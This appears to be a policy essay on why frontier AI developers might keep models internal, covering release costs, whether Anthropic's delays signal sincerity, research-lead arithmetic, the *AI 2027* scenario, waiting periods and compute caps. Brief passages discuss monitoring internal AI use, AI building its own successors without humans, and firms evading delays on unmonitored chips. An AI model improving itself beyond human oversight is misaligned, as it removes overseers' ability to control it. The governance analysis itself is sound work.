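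Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and mentioned a pretraining delay. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Internal-only use could still be a compromise. A model has fewer chances to cause harm when a few thousand employees use it than when millions of customers do, and the developer can monitor every task. This argument is weaker if the developer can also monitor customers' use, as OpenAI does with Astra.

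Employees with direct knowledge of the matter also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Executives who did so might release a dangerous model to sell it, or keep it internal to build the next one faster, so the employees' fear isn't evidence that companies withhold models for profit.

Anonymous accounts are also limited evidence, because people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter, and two dozen sources could be a small minority of the staff. But concern about the pace of development is much more widespread. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* warned that progress might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that competition discourages any one company from slowing down. The signatories asked the US government to support ways of pacing AI development,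 but did not say that current models were too dangerous to sell.

### Costs that only release brings

A developer has to pay for public filters, extra testing and legal compliance only if it releases the model. Internal use is therefore cheaper, even for a firm that never intended to withhold the model.

Some legal duties begin with release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to others. For internal use, large developers mainly have to send the state regular summaries of their own risk assessments. Statement's *Tech Giant Anthropic Echoes Musk With Call for Global AI Pause* describes a US measure under which the government would get access to a model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to trusted partners. A model that never leaves the company would not face that wait. Keeping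 a model internal also avoids the risk that the government will force it off the market. In June, the government did this to Anthropic's best models for twenty days, by Parekh's (2026) count in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*.

Internal use also requires safety measures. OpenAI's monitoring applies to its own research, and a careful firm has to secure its model weights whether or not it has customers.

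Suppose a firm expects to gain $250 million from selling a model, after accounting for chips and competition. Monitoring and security cost $200 million whether or not it sells the model, and filters for public use would cost another $300 million. The firm does best to keep the model internal, because selling it with filters would leave the firm $50 million worse off. If the filters cost only $200 million, it should sell.

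In this example, the firm withholds the model for both safety and commercial reasons. It won't sell the model without filters because it cares about safety, or about its liability, and it won't pay for the filters because they cost more than the sales are worth. An announcement that the model "isn't safe enough to release" would be true but would leave out the commercial reason. This could apply to an exploratory version such as Model 2, which would bring in little extra revenue but would need its own testing.

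Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments for internal deployment too, and to let the government block it. Lifland (2026) quotes and supports this proposal in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Under such a law, a firm would avoid less oversight by keeping a model internal. This would remove some of the advantage of withholding the model and make the firm's motives easier to judge.

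### Are costly delays evidence of sincerity?

Critics say developers exaggerate the dangers of their models to advertise how powerful they are and to encourage rules against open models. According to *Behold Mythos!*, some observers saw Anthropic's emphasis on the dangers of Mythos as an attempt to influence the market. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture, but wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit".

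Amodei's main defence is that caution has cost Anthropic money. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei listed nine examples in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI. One was holding back Mythos-class models from February to June, which Amodei said had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Another was making biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Claude.

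A delay is good evidence of sincerity only if a purely commercial firm would have been unlikely to make it. In terms of probability,

new odds of sincerity = old odds × (chance that a sincere firm delays ÷ chance that a commercial firm delays)

Suppose an observer thinks a firm is equally likely to be sincere or commercial, and a sincere firm would delay 80% of the time. If a commercial firm would delay only 20% of the time, a delay raises the probability that the firm is sincere from 50% to 80%. If delaying costs so little that a commercial firm would do it 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 57%.

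Anthropic's revenue was about $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If selling Mythos would have added 10% to that, the nine weeks between its announcement and Fable 5 cost Anthropic about $800 million in sales. But Anthropic could have made those sales only if it had enough chips. Whether it did is disputed, and the shorter it was of chips, the less revenue it gave up and the less credit it deserves for the delay.

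The November delay may have been an even smaller sacrifice. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The two claims are about different things, since six weeks could matter a good deal to a product's launch date but hardly slow research.

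Anthropic was also in an unusually good position to delay training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion less than two weeks earlier, in the largest stock market debut on record. Its shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence about long-run profit, and Amodei couldn't have counted on the rise, but shareholders evidently did not see the delay as a large sacrifice.

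Amodei's strategy of getting competitors to copy responsible practices, which he calls a "race to the top", complicates his defence. He argues that such practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. If so, caution recovers part of its cost, and a firm motivated only by profit would adopt some of these practices too. The strategy works best when safe practices are also profitable, which is when outsiders can infer least about a developer's motives from its behaviour.

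Anthropic's record shows signs of both safety and commercial motives. In February 2026 it withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them. According to Axios, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Nine months later it delayed a training run anyway. The withdrawal looks like an attempt to protect its freedom to compete, but it also means the old commitment did not force the later delay. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders can't always tell whether Anthropic chose a costly course or was forced into it by circumstances.

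The reason for the November pause could still become much clearer if Anthropic published the standard its classifiers have to meet and outside evaluators confirmed when the classifiers met it. Anyone could then check whether the models went on sale soon afterwards. A long gap would suggest that something other than concern about misuse had delayed the release. Anthropic has not published the records needed for a similar check on Mythos Preview, which would have to show how well the filters worked and how many chips were free each week that spring.

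## How the incentives change as AI automates AI research

Developers already sell models that speed up AI research. If later models do most of that research themselves, withholding them becomes more attractive, because helping rivals (G in the formula for the value of a release) and diverting chips (O) would then hurt the developer more.

O rises because chips begin to replace people. While people direct the research, extra chips help only if the staff have time to use them. Once AI can also direct research, a developer can use any spare chips to run more AI researchers. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that better AI will let the United States turn its roughly ninefold advantage over China in computing power into faster research. The same reasoning applies to a firm that moves chips from serving customers to research.

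AI Frontiers argued in 2025 that a company with sole access to a model that greatly speeds up research would have every reason to guard it. The commentary mentions Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that only Google's staff can use. This is a weak example of hoarding, because outsiders can already buy the ordinary Gemini, and Google trained the assistant on its own data, so selling it might reveal trade secrets.

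### A research lead against lost sales

Suppose firms A and B start level. A trains a model that makes its research 1.5 times as fast. If A releases the model, B can use it too and reaches a speed of 1.4. A's lead grows by

lead gained = months × (A's speed − B's speed)

Over six months, A gains 6 × (1.5 − 1) = 3 months of lead if it withholds the model and 6 × (1.5 − 1.4) = 0.6 months if it releases it. A works at the same speed either way, so the extra 2.4 months come from B working more slowly without the model.

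The table repeats this for larger speed-ups, assuming B always gets four-fifths of A's benefit. Leads are measured in months of research at B's original speed.

| A's speed | B's speed if A releases | Lead if A withholds | Lead if A releases | Extra lead from withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 12 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 54 | 10.8 | 43.2 |

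In return, A gives up six months of sales. If A had Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a tenth of it depended on the model, and half of that tenth was profit, A would lose about $1.7 billion in profit, or $280 million a month. Suppose each extra month of lead later lets A sell a better model for a month before B can match it, which also earns $280 million. At a speed of 1.5, withholding the model earns about $670 million later, so A should release it. At a speed of 3, withholding earns $2.7 billion, so A should withhold. A breaks even at a speed of 2.25, where withholding the model for six months adds six months to its lead.

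This result depends on B staying slow. If B got a similar model as soon as the six months ended and reached a speed of 2.6, it could do 9.6 months' work in less than four. A would have given up six months of sales for a lead of less than four months, so it should have released the model. On these assumptions, withholding a single model is never worthwhile, however large the speed-up. To benefit from withholding, A has to keep B slow for longer by withholding the next model too, or use its lead to gain something that B can't catch up with.

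Compounding could make such a policy worthwhile. If A's research produces a better model after three months and its speed rises from 1.5 to 3, withholding both models gives A a lead of 7.5 months instead of 3. A former scientist at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that the first developer to automate AI research might gain permanent control over the future of AI, and a firm that believed this would accept almost any loss of sales.

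### What works against withholding

The example also assumes that B has no comparable model of its own. If B's own model already gives it a speed of 1.35, access to A's model would raise that by only 0.05, and withholding it for six months would add only 0.3 months to A's lead. The leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, so each can slow the others only slightly by withholding its model.

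A could also sell the model but filter out requests about AI development, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. If the filter held B to a speed of 1.1, withholding the model entirely would add only 0.6 months to A's lead, a quarter of the original figure. The filter would have to catch rivals who disguise their work, and it would become more valuable as the model improved.

Withholding can slow A's own research if the lost sales would have paid for chips. Kwa's formula gives computing power a weight of 0.45, so a firm with 20% fewer research chips works about 10% more slowly. With that cut, A's speed would fall from 1.5 to 1.36, and six months of withholding would add 2.1 months of lead instead of 3. A firm with plenty of cash can delay the slowdown for a while, and withholding also frees the chips customers would have used.

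The speed-ups may also level off. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and some research is harder to check.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, models AI research in three steps. Researchers test ideas in small experiments, run the best ones at full scale, and then find out whether a better score means a better model in real use. AI can learn to predict which ideas will work at scale, because the results are easy to measure. It is harder to train AI to judge what will help in real use. If AI's judgment improves a sixth as fast there, the model predicts AI that can do nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. If it improves equally fast at both, the date is June 2027. The slower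 rate is an assumption rather than a measurement, but it changes the answer by 20 months.

Tom Reed argues, in an essay quoted by ronbodkin, that most of the data needed for superintelligence outside coding will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If so, a developer needs customers to learn from. A firm that withheld its best model could still study how customers used its older ones, but it would learn less about the tasks that only the new model can do.

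Governments may also refuse to let a firm keep such a model to itself. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests requiring AI companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 70%, on serving outside customers. This rule would make O much smaller, because a firm that withheld its best model still couldn't use that computing power for research. But a government might prefer secrecy if it wanted the model for its own use or feared that other countries would copy it.

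### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues asked researchers about these incentives in August and September 2025 and published the results in March 2026. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found them through published papers, conference workshops and personal contacts.

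Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies and governments would increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty clearly addressed whether companies would release models that could speed up AI research. Ten of them expected these models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that it would depend on the company.

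| Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
| --- | --- |
| **For keeping models internal** | |
| Release would help competitors | 12 |
| Computing power is limited | 10 |
| Capabilities would spread to others, including through distillation | 6 |
| **For releasing them** | |
| Financial pressure | 10 |
| Government intervention | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | 6 |
| Outsiders have expertise and uses that the developer lacks | 4 |
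| Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

These counts show how often a reason came up, not how much weight people gave it. The first author alone sorted the reasons into groups, so nobody measured whether a second person would have sorted them the same way. The team used Claude to classify each person's overall position from the transcripts.

Even in a random sample, ten out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 30% to 70%. This sample was not random, because the team looked for people who had written about AI improving itself, and those who accepted the invitation may have been unusually interested in the subject.

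The order of the questions may have influenced the answers too. Before asking about release, the interviewers asked whether participants had read *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which the leading company keeps its best models to itself.

The interviewers defined these systems as AI able to "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Fable 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra both seem to meet that definition, and both went on sale. Taken literally, the forecast that companies would keep such models internal has been wrong so far. Many participants probably had much stronger systems in mind, and it is not yet clear whether companies will keep those internal.

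### Release in the *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain whose competitors start out three to nine months behind it. Its authors later explained that, at the time of publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

| Date in the scenario | Model | Speed of algorithmic progress | What OpenBrain does with it |
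| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | Uses it in-house, then releases it |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Keeps it internal |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | Keeps it internal |
| July 2027 | Agent-3-mini | Not given | Releases it |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 times | Uses it for research in-house |

OpenBrain releases Agent-1 after competitors match its older public model. It releases Agent-3-mini after competitors launch models that approach the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. Agent-3-mini is a distilled version of Agent-3 that costs a tenth as much, so OpenBrain can sell a better product than its competitors while keeping its best model internal.

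In the AI 2027 scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain cites the dangers of its Agent-2 model as its reason for not releasing it, but really wants to concentrate on research. Further training is also still improving the model, so the company sees no particular reason to launch a product yet. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, predicts that companies won't release many new models while AI is rapidly improving itself, because they would rather spend the resources on speeding up that progress. This opportunity cost would exist even if rivals could learn nothing from a release.

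It is too early to test most of this against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, the real world in December 2026 would be roughly where the scenario was in July 2026, and OpenBrain's decision to withhold Agent-2 would fall in August 2027.

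Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, instead judges from METR's work at Anthropic that research is several months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's speed-ups cover only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that making algorithmic progress four times as fast roughly doubles overall progress, because about half of past progress came from more computing power. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which would put it level with Agent-3.

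By that point in the scenario, OpenBrain has stopped selling its best models. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both put new top models on sale. So if Mowshowitz is right about the pace, real companies have been slower to withhold their models than the scenario suggests. They have closer competitors than OpenBrain does, which makes withholding less useful. They may also lose more revenue by withholding, since Lifland and Kokotajlo report that OpenAI's revenue had reached about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario predicted.

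Anthropic's pause on new releases later that month looks more like OpenBrain's decision. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei explained the pause by saying safety and security had to keep up with the pace of development. OpenBrain could have given the same explanation. But it puts Agent-2 straight to work on research, while Anthropic, according to Johnson, also limited its employees' use of a new model.

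### Waiting periods

A waiting period reduces the research lead a firm gets from having a model first. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes a law that would bar everyone, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei wants to stop AI from building its own successors without human involvement, while allowing the routine research help that models have given for years.

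Anthropic's own experiment lasts only 14 days per model. Suppose a firm releases each model fifteen weeks after its staff could first use it, as Anthropic did with the step from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. If the model makes research 1.5 times as fast and rivals have nothing similar, a waiting period has these effects:

| Waiting period | Weeks of exclusive research use before release | Research lead gained |
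| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15 | 7.5 weeks |
| 14 days | 13 | 6.5 weeks |
| 60 days | 6.4 | 3.2 weeks |
| 90 days | 2.1 | 1.1 weeks |

The firm could regain its 15 weeks of exclusive use by releasing the model later. With a 90-day wait, it would have to hold the model back for nearly 28 weeks, almost doubling its lost sales. A long waiting period therefore makes a research lead much more expensive.

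The effect on release also depends on whose research has to wait. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes rules that cover only a developer's internal use from uniform rules that also cover outside users. Under an internal-only rule, a firm that released its model immediately would let rivals use it for AI research first. In the paper's two-firm example, the releasing firm, A, would work at a speed of 1 and its rival, B, at 1.4, so A would fall behind by 0.4 months every month. A would do better to delay release until its wait ended. A uniform rule removes this reason to delay, and Amodei's wording seems to describe a uniform rule.

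Anthropic's experiment should rarely affect release dates, because a general release usually takes much longer than 14 days to prepare. But it binds only Anthropic, so the company's research slows while its rivals can use their own new models immediately. A law that applied to every developer would slow each firm's research without putting any of them behind.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes several authors of *AI 2027*, has modelled how much time these measures would buy:

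| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The 14-day estimate assumes that a developer keeps up the practice throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has called its version an experiment. Lifland still expects such a practice to buy more time than Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, because the waiting period repeats with each new model.

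The delays probably grow over time because the same wait becomes a bigger handicap as progress speeds up. A three-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one when models improve slowly, but far behind it when they improve quickly. If progress is slower than the AI Futures Project expects, a waiting period will burden developers less and achieve less.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest a much longer wait, perhaps nine months, between the end of a model's training and its use in research. The best downloadable models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap persisted, rivals would usually have an equally good model by the time a firm could use its new one for research, so withholding it would give the firm almost no research lead. The firm could still withhold the model for other reasons, such as preventing distillation.

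Under a waiting period, a firm can still use its chips to run experiments and older AI assistants. A cap on the computing power it uses to improve its models would free those chips for customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In its example of a somewhat looser limit, the share of computing power used to improve models falls from 64% to 19%, and the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. With that many chips available for customers, a firm would have a stronger reason to release its best model. elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

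Either rule gives companies a reason to cheat, which grows stronger as models become more useful for research. A company could claim to be waiting while running the new model on unmonitored chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore argues that outsiders can verify a delay in internal use only if companies regularly report how they use their computing power and independent auditors check the reports.
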